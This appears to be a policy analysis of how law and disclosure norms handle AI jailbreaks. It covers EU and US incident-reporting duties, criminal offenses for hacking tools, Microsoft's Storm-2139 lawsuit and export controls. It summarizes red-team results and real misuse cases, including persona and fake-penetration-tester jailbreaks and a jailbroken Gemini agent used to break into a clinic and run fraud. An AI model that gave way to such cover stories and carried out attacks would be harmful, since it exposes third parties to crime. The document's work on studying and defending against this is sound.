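Suppose a tool that defeats a deployed model's safeguards appears on a public code site on a Monday. A large company runs the model on its own servers and sells access in Europe and the United States. It has signed the Code of Practice. Its staff find the tool on Tuesday and confirm that it works. On Friday they get good evidence that a criminal used the tool to break into a retailer's network and steal customer records.

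On Tuesday the company has no incident to report in Europe, but it must decide whether the tool undermines its reasons for considering the model safe. If so, it must reassess the risk, act on the result and update its Model Report within a reasonable time.

The Code also defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A foiled attack would qualify more easily than a tool that nobody is known to have used. A near miss does not trigger its own incident-reporting deadline, but it can be a reason for a developer to update its report, even when it involves another company's similar model. Competitors therefore have reason to test a newly released jailbreak tool on their own systems.

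The Code requires an initial report within five days when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, or when the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". If the theft is serious enough, Friday's evidence means the report is due by the following Wednesday. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

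The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the company to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and to submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The report must eventually explain how the attacker got around the safeguards. That would give the AI Office a detailed account of the jailbreak, but the Code does not require the company to send it to other developers.

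#### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability under the Cyber Resilience Act?

The company may also have duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which governs the security of hardware and software products. The Act's reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026. Policy Pulse summarizes the deadlines as 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. The first two, for an early warning and a fuller notification, run from when the manufacturer becomes aware that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability. The third, for the final report, runs from when a fix or other remedy is available.

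The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A jailbreak depends on such a weakness. EU law also defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that harm people other than a system's users. A jailbreak could therefore still exploit a vulnerability under the Act even if the model keeps running normally.

It is less clear whether the model is part of a "product with digital elements". The Act covers products on the EU market and remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs to function. If a phone app depends on its developer's own model, the Act probably covers that model. It probably does not cover a chatbot available only through a website, or a model that other businesses reach only over the internet.

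Even if the product qualifies, the tool's publication does not start the reporting deadline. The deadline starts only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. Friday's criminal arguably did that, because the developer owns the system and its terms forbid such use. If the criminal had downloaded an open-weight model and jailbroken it at home, they would have owned the system, and the definition would not apply.

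The company could also point to the Act's recitals, which describe active exploitation as a security breach that results from a flaw in the product. That description fits a stolen password better than a dangerous answer, and in this case the criminal breached the retailer's network, not the developer's. A cautious company with a covered app would still send an early warning by Saturday and a notification by Monday. But a regulator could reasonably conclude that most jailbreaks fall outside the reporting duty, even though many fit the definition of a vulnerability.

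#### What each text requires

In the American states, the theft would probably not lead to a report, because it falls far below the thresholds and a human directed the attack. The table shows what each text requires for Monday's tool and what would trigger a deadline.

| Text | Duty when the tool appears | What starts the reporting clock | When the first report is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | None for this model, and high-risk duties begin only in 2027 or 2028 | Nothing in this article | None |
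| AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and mitigate any systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report if necessary | Awareness of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report | Awareness of active exploitation, if the model is part of a covered product | 24 hours |
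| NIST AI 800-1 | None, because the draft is voluntary | Nothing | None |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the company's published framework promises | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Whatever the company's published framework promises | Determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Whatever the company's published framework promises | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent danger to life |

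The reporting deadlines start running only when harm or exploitation occurs, so the developer can stay silent about the tool during the days when telling an authority would be most useful. Between Tuesday and Friday, it could have warned other companies or asked a government for help finding out who had downloaded the tool. The Code allows this but sets no deadline. A short report on any public jailbreak that enabled severe misuse would give authorities earlier notice, although they would need a way to dismiss reports about the many tools that fail or do little harm.

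Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an attack create another problem, because a company that never looks for attacks may not learn of them. The Code's monitoring duty partly corrects this by requiring signatories to also consider research papers, social media and incident databases when they look for serious incidents. This would make it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a popular jailbreak tool.

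### Can any developer withstand every public attack?

The obvious objection to requiring developers to resist every attack is that no developer can. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system whose safeguards it has examined, and some of its jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding and exploiting software flaws. The testers had privileged access before release, so ordinary attackers would probably need longer. But if specialists can do this to a leading company's model within hours, a duty to resist every attack would amount to a ban on releasing the model.

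The European texts require adequate protection rather than perfect protection. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, and the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust". Signatories often have to match or exceed the state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice. They must also leave a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards. A company can therefore comply even if a jailbreak succeeds, provided that it prepared for one.

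California, New York and Illinois avoid the objection differently. Their laws regulate plans, disclosure and very large harms, but set no standard for resistance to jailbreaks. Developers can comply with these laws, but customers learn little from that compliance about whether a published attack still works.

The flexible European standard also has a drawback. After almost any successful attack, a developer can argue that its safeguards were as good as anyone's, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to disagree. This argument weakens as the attack gets older. A company may be blameless for failing to foresee a new tool, but it has much less excuse if the unmodified tool still works months later and its competitors have blocked it.

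A duty limited to known attacks is easier to defend than a general duty of robustness. A regulator or standards body could keep a list of public attacks, run them against each model and publish the results. Developers would know in advance which attacks their models had to withstand. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence that a few examples can help block a whole class of jailbreaks suggests that developers could meet this duty for hosted models.

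Companies tested against a list of known attacks could block the listed prompts and nothing else. Testers could reduce this problem by adding unpublished variations of each attack. They would also have to measure how often the model refused harmless requests, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

This view is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because people who want to misuse a model will keep the old version even if the developer publishes a safer one. Once the parameters are public, the developer is no longer the party best able to reduce the harm, so the main argument for holding it responsible for later fixes doesn't apply.

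The developer of an open-weight model can still be responsible for the decision to release it. The Code requires safeguards to suit the model's "release and distribution strategy" and lists withholding the parameters at first as an example. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and would allow open release only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively mitigate the risks. For an open-weight model, that means testing before release how easily someone can remove the safeguards, and assuming that someone will remove them.

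## The case for legal limits on the tools themselves

Duties on AI developers do not apply to someone who packages and sells a jailbreak. Supporters of legal limits would make it illegal to create or supply some tools, so that the police can act before a customer uses one. They argue that a law punishing only the attack comes too late for the victim and lets suppliers profit from other people's crimes.

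The argument for restricting the tools themselves comes from ordinary computer crime. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, which guides prosecutors in England and Wales, describes a teenager named Mudd who wrote a program that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He sometimes used it himself, and he sold it to others. Its users launched 1.7 million attacks on well over half a million internet addresses and domain names, so stopping Mudd earlier would have done far more good than stopping any one customer.

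The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which accompanies the main international treaty on computer crime, makes the same case. It favors prohibiting dangerous acts "at the source" because criminals often need "hacker tools", and their demand can create a black market. It cites a 1929 treaty against counterfeiting money as a precedent.

This reasoning is strongest for paid jailbreak services, whose customers may be unable to write an attack themselves. It is weaker for a free prompt on a public forum, because nobody is profiting from the prompt and convicting its author would not remove the copies.

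### The Budapest Convention and the EU directive

The treaty reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) opened for signature in Budapest in November 2001. Article 6 requires countries to criminalize possessing, producing, selling, procuring for use, importing, distributing or otherwise making available two kinds of item. The first is a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access to a computer system, illegal interception of data, damage to data or serious interference with a system. The second is a password, access code or similar data that can open a computer system.

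The person must act intentionally and "without right", and must intend the item to be used for one of those four crimes. Article 6 does not impose liability on people with other purposes, such as authorized testing or the protection of a computer system. According to the explanatory report, "making available" includes putting a tool online for others to use. Posting code in a public repository would therefore count as making it available, but would not be a crime without the criminal intent.

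Countries may opt out of most of this. The only part they must apply is the ban on selling, distributing or making available passwords and access codes, so a country can join the treaty without outlawing attack programs.

None of this wording was written with AI models in mind, so applying it to jailbreaks requires inference. The explanatory report defines a program as a set of instructions that a computer can execute to achieve an intended result, and an attack script fits that definition. A jailbreak prompt is ordinary text that a model processes, and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether it is a program. A list of harmful questions like AdvBench is not a program and does not give anyone access to a system. A prompt is probably not "similar data" to a password either, because the user has normally logged in before typing it.

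The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) builds on the treaty. Its Article 7, *Tools used for committing offences*, covers nearly the same acts and items, so the same inferences apply. Unlike the treaty, it does not cover possession, and it lets member states exempt minor cases.

Article 7 applies only to people who intend the tool to be used for a crime, but it contains no exception for testing. According to the directive's preamble, people who make tools for legitimate purposes lack this intent, and testing at a company's request is not criminal. A researcher who attacks a model uninvited would have to rely on having no criminal intent.

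The preamble also calls on member states to try to provide legal ways of finding and reporting security gaps, and encourages them to provide for liability where an organization has clearly failed to protect itself appropriately against cyberattacks. It is unclear whether weak model safeguards would count as such a failure. EFF, an American digital rights group, told EU lawmakers at the draft stage that it doubted the directive was needed and considered the treaty already too restrictive.

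### Britain's broader offense

Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act covers "any article", including any program or data in electronic form. Prompts, datasets and scripts would all qualify, so the British offense covers the widest range of material of the four.

It also covers more states of mind. A person commits an offense by making, adapting, supplying or offering an article intending it to be used to commit, or help commit, certain computer crimes. A supplier who intends no crime can still be guilty if they believe the article is likely to be used for one. Obtaining an article for criminal use or for supply to criminals is also an offense. According to the official notes to *Section 42*, a 2015 amendment, the earlier wording fell short of the EU directive on procuring tools for use. The maximum penalty is two years in prison.

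Section 3A has no exception for testing, but the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on what "likely" means partly makes up for this. Prosecutors should consider what the tool does, whether its maker developed it solely for crime, whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes, and what thought the supplier gave to who would use it. The guidance distinguishes between sharing a tool with a closed, vetted list of security professionals and posting it openly. A conviction requires the supplier to believe that misuse is likely, so suspecting that someone may misuse the tool is not enough.

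Suppose a researcher posts a prompt that gets a chatbot to write working hacking tools, and predicts in the accompanying paper that criminals will probably use it. A prosecutor could use that prediction as evidence that the researcher believed criminal use was likely. Most ethics statements only acknowledge that misuse is possible, which is legally safer. Still, the rule gives authors a reason to be less candid about risks that conferences now ask them to describe.

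The CyberUp Campaign's *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) criticized an update to the guidance as part of a wider push to reform the Act. In at least one case described by the Crown Prosecution Service, Lewys Martin admitted a section 3A offense together with offenses for attacks he had carried out, so the tool offense did not serve its supporters' aim of intervening before an attack.

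### Germany's court ruling on dual-use tools

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords, other security codes, or computer programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. Other sections extend the offense to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers. The original maximum sentence was one year in prison.

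Before lawmakers passed the German law on hacking tools, the law professor Georg Borges warned Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, that it might punish software development too broadly. The government had already answered similar concerns from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states. It said that the law did not cover a program merely because it could be misused, and that testers, teachers and developers of security software were not preparing a crime. Two years later, The Register (2009) still described the law as broad enough to cover password crackers and penetration-testing tools when someone makes or shares them to prepare a crime.

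The worry had already come before Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). One complainant managed a company that tested clients' networks by trying to break into them, partly with malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave his students security tools and put them on his website, where anyone could download them. He believed a few students used them illegally, and he had heard of cases.

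The court declined to take up the complaints in May 2009. According to the law reporter's headnotes, section 202c covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of committing the listed crimes, and that intention must be objectively evident. It is not enough that a program is particularly well suited to crime, so the offense does not cover dual-use tools. Security testers may also obtain and pass on malicious programs for tests that a system's owner has agreed to.

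The professor is in much the same position as a researcher who posts attack code on GitHub knowing that some visitors will misuse it. By inference, section 202c would not apply to code written for research, such as the program Zou and colleagues released. It probably would not cover prompts and datasets whatever their purpose, because they are neither programs nor security codes.

The last column of this table is inferred from the wording of the laws.

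| Law | State of mind | Provision for testing | Jailbreak material of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Intends use in a listed computer crime | Yes, in the article | Scripts; prompts doubtful; question lists no |
| EU Directive, Article 7 | Intends use in a listed computer crime | In the preamble | Scripts; prompts doubtful; question lists no |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intends criminal use or, for suppliers, believes it likely | None in the section; prosecutors consider legitimate use | Scripts, prompts and datasets |
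| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Prepares a listed computer crime | None in the section; the court's reading protects agreed tests | Scripts only |

### Is jailbreaking itself a computer crime?

These laws cover a tool only if it is the right kind of item and is also meant for a listed crime or, in Britain, at least likely to be used for one. The most direct argument for including jailbreak tools is that a person who gets around a hosted model's safeguards gains illegal access to the company's computer.

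The argument is fairly weak for an ordinary chatbot. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines access as entering all or part of a system and excludes merely sending it an email or a file. A customer who types a prompt seems closer to the sender of a message than to an intruder.

EU law adds two difficulties. The directive requires the intruder to infringe a security measure, and it is debatable whether training a model to refuse counts as one, since refusals mainly protect people outside the system. The preamble also rejects criminal liability where a breach of terms of service is the only basis for the case, so a customer who broke only the company's rule against jailbreaking could rely on that passage.

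German law is similar. *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (2024), from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that people given control over data do not lose their entitlement to it merely by using it in breach of a contract. The offense also requires them to overcome protection against unauthorized access. A court would have to settle whether a chatbot's unwanted answer counts as protected data at all.

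British prosecutors may have a better argument. In the *Allison* case, the House of Lords held that an employee who was allowed to view some accounts committed an offense by viewing others, because her employer had clearly limited her authority. An AI company could argue that its terms set similar limits on what a customer may obtain from a model. The customer could reply that they had permission to use the program and that the model composed a new answer instead of opening a forbidden file.

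The argument is stronger if a jailbreak reveals another customer's data or makes an AI agent run commands on the company's servers, because that looks much more like a conventional break-in. It is weaker if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

Prosecutors could also consider the crime a jailbreak helps someone commit afterward. If a person sells a prompt that makes a model write ransomware, and intends customers to use the ransomware, the prompt arguably helps those customers commit a computer crime. The British wording expressly covers such assistance. Under the treaty, prosecutors would have to show that the seller designed the tool primarily for computer crime, which is harder with a universal jailbreak because it works on all kinds of requests.

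Laws against tools for computer crime mostly do not cover the jailbreaks that developers fear most. A prompt that unlocks help with a pathogen may be more dangerous than one that unlocks help with hacking, but making a pathogen is not an offense against computer systems. Other criminal laws may apply to a supplier who intends to help with a weapon.

### Can anyone read intent from code?

Critics of these offenses object that attackers and defenders use the same software. A program's code does not always reveal its purpose, which is one reason antivirus software misses some malicious programs and blocks some harmless ones. Prosecutors therefore have to infer the purpose from circumstances, and researchers may avoid lawful work because they cannot predict what a prosecutor will infer.

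The Budapest Convention covers a tool only if it is designed primarily for crime and its supplier intends criminal use. Its drafters reached this compromise after long debate. They considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive design would be nearly impossible to prove. They also rejected covering every device and relying on the user's intent alone. According to the explanatory report, the design requirement alone should exclude dual-use devices in most cases.

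That answer works reasonably well for network scanners, which administrators use every day for maintenance, but less well for jailbreaks. A jailbreak prompt's only function is to defeat safeguards, and testers need it to do that as much as criminals do. PyRIT at least has a range of features for security teams, but when someone posts a single working prompt without explanation, nothing in its design indicates who it is for.

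The case then depends mostly on the supplier's intent, which the surrounding facts can help establish. Advertising a jailbreak to fraudsters, charging by the month and including stolen account details is good evidence of malicious intent, while a university team's decision to publish its method, results and advice for defenders is evidence against it. The difficult cases are anonymous posts with no stated purpose, where the intent requirement will probably protect some malicious people along with the curious ones.

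### Rules that depend less on intent

China regulates publication more directly. Its Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which took effect on 1 September 2021, generally forbid publishing a vulnerability before the product's provider offers a fix. Anyone who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess it jointly with the provider and report to two ministries. The rules also prohibit publishing or supplying programs and tools made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities and endanger network security.

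The ban on tools refers to a harmful purpose, but the limits on timing also apply to well-meaning researchers. The regulations also require providers to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Researchers may not give unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's provider.

Whether a jailbreak is a "security vulnerability" under these rules must again be inferred. If it is, a researcher in China who found one affecting several models could tell each foreign developer about the flaw in its own product, but could not send the unpublished details to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The rules would thus enforce part of coordinated disclosure but obstruct efforts to warn several companies through one center. They would also make it very difficult to openly publish a jailbreak that no one can fully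 fix.

In the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the British government proposed making it an offense to create, possess or supply AI tools made or adapted to generate sexual abuse images of children. This narrow scope avoids much of the dispute about intent, because a tool made for that purpose has almost no legitimate use.

Testing whether a general image model will produce such material may itself create an illegal image. In November 2025 the government therefore proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organizations run these tests. The proposal would protect testers who have prior authorization, which is easier to verify than good intentions, but it would leave out independent researchers who have not been approved.

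Such an offense could plausibly cover a prompt or modified model made specifically to produce these images, but it is less likely to cover a general jailbreak that might also produce them. This approach would be hard to extend to cyberattacks, because defenders regularly need the same outputs as attackers.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

A company can also sue the supplier of a jailbreak tool. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. It later named four of them, who it said were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group, which it calls Storm-2139, used stolen customer credentials to reach its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed its safeguards and sold access to others. Customers used this access to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

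Microsoft sued under federal computer fraud, racketeering, trademark and anti-circumvention laws, and also claimed trespass and interference with its business relationships. The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft seized a website it described as central to the operation.

These early orders disrupted the service but did not decide whether evading the safeguards would have been unlawful on its own. The stolen credentials make the case much easier than one against someone who uses a jailbreak through their own paid account. The credentials also resemble the passwords and access codes in Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the one category whose supply every member country must criminalize.

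A later American ruling makes it harder to treat a toolmaker as an intruder. In August 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity over a browser with a built-in AI agent. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's servers within the meaning of the computer fraud law, because the user had directed the agent. It left open Amazon's claims for breach of contract and other civil wrongs.

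The court was not considering jailbreaks, and its rulings do not bind courts in Virginia. By analogy, though, someone who publishes an attack script does not access a model whenever a stranger runs the script. Storm-2139 allegedly went further by running the service and supplying the credentials.

### Export controls

Governments can also restrict sending a tool abroad without banning it at home. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on dual-use exports, according to Techzine's coverage of the June 2026 US export order on two Anthropic models. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", which broadly means programs that evade a device's defenses to take data or run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating such software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion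 software itself.

The measure was aimed largely at companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, security researchers objected that it could require a license to explain a flaw to a foreign vendor or colleague. The technical knowledge needed to develop an exploit is often what a vendor needs to fix the product. The US government withdrew the proposal and sought changes to the international text.

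Techzine reports that Katie Moussouris belonged to the expert group that worked on the renegotiation, and that the group secured exemptions for defensive security work. The 2017 revision excluded technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. It also focused the software controls more narrowly on systems that command and control intrusion software.

Most jailbreaks probably fall outside these controls even without the exemptions, because a prompt that changes a chatbot's answer does not usually take over a device or alter how its programs run. An automated attack on an AI agent could come closer to being covered if it made the agent extract data or execute an outsider's commands. Both points are inferences from the definition.

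US export rules also exclude most published software and information, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. An attack script in an open repository would ordinarily qualify. The same script sent privately to a vetted researcher abroad would not count as published, so if it were on the control list, the sender might need a license or an exception. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure could cover a private report to the affected developer, but it would less clearly cover sending the code to a foreign university to test a new defense.

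## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

The exemptions for defensive work in export controls are based on the assumption that defenders gain more from shared attack details than attackers do. Whether that holds for jailbreaks depends on whether a public tool lets attackers do anything they could not already do, and whether defenders can use the same publication to fix the vulnerability. If both are true of a release, the result depends on who acts first.

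Supporters of open publication think attackers gain little from it and defenders gain a great deal. Supporters of coordinated disclosure agree that defenders benefit but want to give them a head start. People who favor restricted access think a few attacks would help malicious people so much that no public benefit justifies releasing them. Those who would hold developers responsible care mainly about whether the developer acts on the published attack. Supporters of legal limits worry about people who buy jailbreak tools they could never have built themselves.

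### Attackers who tried public jailbreaks

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), an early account of attackers using public jailbreaks, examines how government-backed hackers and propaganda campaigns used the Gemini web application. It describes "a handful of cases" in which someone pasted in a public jailbreak prompt and added a request for something like ransomware. These attempts failed. One hacking group used a public prompt to request code for flooding a website with traffic, then abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Fortune (2025) noted that attempts to get around the safeguards were less common than uses such as research.

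Google was assessing its own product, and the models have changed a lot since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, describes state-linked hackers using invented scenarios in which they told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing a device for flaws. Google calls this technique simple, and anyone can try it without downloading anything. Attackers had put more effort into getting accounts. They reached premium models anonymously through automated registration and resold access, and switched to new accounts as needed.

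There is better evidence that attackers use other kinds of published code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported that a suspected state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted that method. Anthropic points out that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same tooling. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a suspected China-linked group using two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm.

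These frameworks organize and automate the steps of a break-in. They are not jailbreaks, and a model with good safeguards could still refuse to take part. But they suggest that attackers adopt software that saves them work, so a convenient jailbreak kit would presumably appeal to them too.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation (training another model on a model's answers). Yet outside researchers reportedly jailbroke Fable 5 within days of its release. A working jailbreak can evidently exist for some time without the developer finding any criminal using it. Anthropic credits its safeguards for finding so little misuse. Other explanations are that Fable 5 was new and was offline for part of the period, or that some misuse went unnoticed.

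All of the developers' reports leave out misuse that the developers didn't notice. A company can easily recognize a famous prompt when someone pastes it into a chatbot, but may never notice a private jailbreak that works. Its records may therefore exaggerate how much attackers rely on public prompts and how often their attempts fail.

Some attackers may not need a jailbreak, and publishing one doesn't help them if the model already answers their requests. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) reported that many of the models it tested for its benchmark gave meaningful help with making a bomb or planning a mass-casualty attack in reply to simple questions.

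### Boko Haram and the Russian criminals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals as evidence that malicious people already use jailbreaks. The underlying accounts support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that publishing jailbreaks causes harm.

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees described using chatbots to improve explosives, identify captured equipment and review attacks afterwards. Previous evidence of terrorists using AI mostly concerned propaganda and recruitment, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

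HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that foreign operatives visited one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught selected commanders in person how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. When a chatbot refused a request, trained users could ask the trainers for help or switch accounts. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up to commanders or a dedicated AI unit.

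The trainers may have learned their methods from public sources, but HSToday does not trace those methods to any published prompt, code or paper. Once trainers know a method, they can teach it offline, so taking down the original source would not help much. But a group that needs foreign trainers probably has few members who could invent an attack, so it would benefit from a ready-made one.

Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities or test whether the group's methods would defeat the latest safeguards. Former members spoke of bigger explosions and better-coordinated attacks. They may well be right, but interviews can't easily separate the effect of a chatbot from that of more practice or better materials.

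The evidence on chemical and biological weapons is even thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some former members declared an "unequivocal willingness" to use them. Juelich is more cautious in her own summary, quoted in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. She writes that some members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and that its use of AI "remains conventional". She treats this as a warning about what terrorists might seek in future.

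Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not name the Russian criminals, but they may mean "bandcampro", a Russian-speaking man who worked alone. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that he held more than 200 sessions with Google's command-line AI agent between 19 March and 21 April 2026. He told Gemini that he was an authorized penetration tester, someone hired by a system's owner to break in, and used it to control eight computers in a dental clinic and get into the clinic's database.

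According to Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, he also used a jailbroken Gemini to run a cryptocurrency fraud against Americans, rotate stolen access keys and guess victims' passwords. He had run the Telegram channel behind the fraud for five years but began automating it with AI only in September 2025. AI seems to have increased the amount of work he could do more than it gave him new methods of attack. His cover story was simple enough that he could have thought of it himself.

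A second case is closer to misuse through publication. On 13 March 2026, a Russian-speaking hacker called "Trim" posted methods on a criminal forum that he claimed would bypass Claude Opus's safeguards, according to Cyber Security News' *Russian Hacker Jailbreaks Claude*. He reportedly built an automated hacking platform on jailbroken models. People like Trim do not follow conference rules or wait for embargoes to end, so stricter norms for researchers would affect him only if he depended on their work. Laws against supplying criminal tools are more relevant to him.

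### How long experts need to find a new jailbreak

Withholding an attack achieves less if capable attackers can soon find another. The best figures on how quickly they can do so come from specialists who test models at the request of governments or companies. CNAS collected several of these figures, including one from Fable 5's documentation, and *Policy Pulse* reported the result for GPT-5.6.

| Date | Target | Testers | Result |
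|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Anthropic's defenses | Not named by CNAS | No universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | A universal jailbreak within six hours |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | UK AI Security Institute | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer agent tasks within days |
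| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | UK AI Security Institute, with privileged access before release | Universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours |

Anthropic's January result is the best evidence that developers can make jailbreaking much harder. According to CNAS, it was the first time that the company's method had produced no universal jailbreak. Testers averaged about 116 attempts an hour over 1,700 hours, so they probably automated many of the attempts or made only small changes between them. CNAS does not say how skilled the testers were, which questions they had to get answered or whether Anthropic could ban their accounts. Without those details, readers cannot tell whether the result means that a criminal would need years to succeed or that the testers lacked a good method.

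The later results make it difficult to argue that the January defenses had solved the problem of jailbreaks, but they do not prove that defenses got worse. Two of the results concern another company's models, and CNAS does not describe the Fable 5 jailbreak as universal. The January hours are also a cumulative total, so they are hard to compare with the time one expert team took to succeed.

CNAS links the faster discoveries to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that the UK institute described in February, and writes that it began a new era of easier discovery. That may be true, but the institute both invented the method and ran the later tests, so it would have been just as fast if it had never published the paper. To show that publication helped attackers, someone would have to find an outsider who rebuilt the method from the paper and used it.

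Keeping jailbreaks secret probably doesn't stop a well-funded intelligence service, because experts can write their own quickly. If its staff can produce a jailbreak in a day, a published one saves them only a day. Publication may help people with no relevant skill far more, since they might never have succeeded alone, but they may also be less able to use a dangerous answer. Their lack of skill is becoming less of a limit in cyber tasks, where a jailbroken agent can do some of the work itself.

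People with moderate skill can also combine public techniques. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining only simple, public methods. A developer that blocks each published prompt separately may still be vulnerable to combinations of them. The other two models apparently resisted equally public material, which is mildly encouraging for defense.

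### Whether developers can fix what others publish

Google thinks a disclosure program is the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because, in its view, fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a few examples can be enough. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a fix. Google is right if a fix has to remove the underlying weakness, which no training method yet does, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have the better argument if stopping a particular family of attacks is enough. To do that, a developer can collect examples of a new attack, write variations on them, and train a classifier to recognize the whole family. The developer then needs to test the classifier on variations left out of its training and on harmless requests that look similar.

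Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures for how many examples this takes or how long the protection lasts. The other evidence is indirect. HarmBench's training method greatly improved resistance to one published attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both built countermeasures after the UK institute privately showed them Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but nobody has published how well those work. The public prompts that failed against Gemini in 2025 may have failed because its developer learned from what others posted, or because Gemini already had adequate safeguards. None of this evidence shows how many days a developer takes to block an attack after seeing it, which is what anyone setting an embargo most needs to know.

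A developer can learn as much from a private report of an attack as from a published one, since both supply the examples it needs. The defensive benefit of publication therefore goes mostly to people who were not told privately, including developers outside the usual networks, academics who want to test a new defense, and customers deciding whether to rely on a model. Publication can also put pressure on a company that ignored the private report.

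This weakens the claim that an attack must be public before anyone can defend against it, but it does not support permanent secrecy, because most of those people would never receive the private report.

### What an embargo can achieve

An embargo is most useful when the developer can act faster than attackers can find the same weakness. If a classifier update takes a week and someone dangerous would need a year to rediscover the weakness, a short delay prevents nearly all of the misuse that publication would add. The delay achieves very little if the developer does nothing for three months.

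A developer can block a particular attack during an embargo and keep working on the underlying weakness afterwards. Google's position, taken at face value, implies instead that no reasonable embargo would be long enough. A complete fix is difficult, so publication should not have to wait for one, but that difficulty is a poor reason to refuse the report.

The speed of the UK institute's work is a somewhat stronger argument against embargoes than for them. Someone else may already have found a similar jailbreak, and during the delay customers do not know that their supplier's safeguards are weak. An embargo can still hold back people who lack the skill to find a jailbreak themselves, who probably outnumber the experts. It is unknown how many of them would ever misuse a published one.

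Delaying publication can also give other developers time to prepare, but only if someone tells them about the jailbreak. If a researcher reports a universal jailbreak to only one company before publishing it, the others have no chance to prepare, however long the delay.

Embargoes also depend on researchers continuing to see them as fair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to an independent researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. They present this as a warning of what happens when companies make legal threats or go back on good-faith commitments. A company that uses every embargo to delay bad publicity may get less notice of the next flaw.

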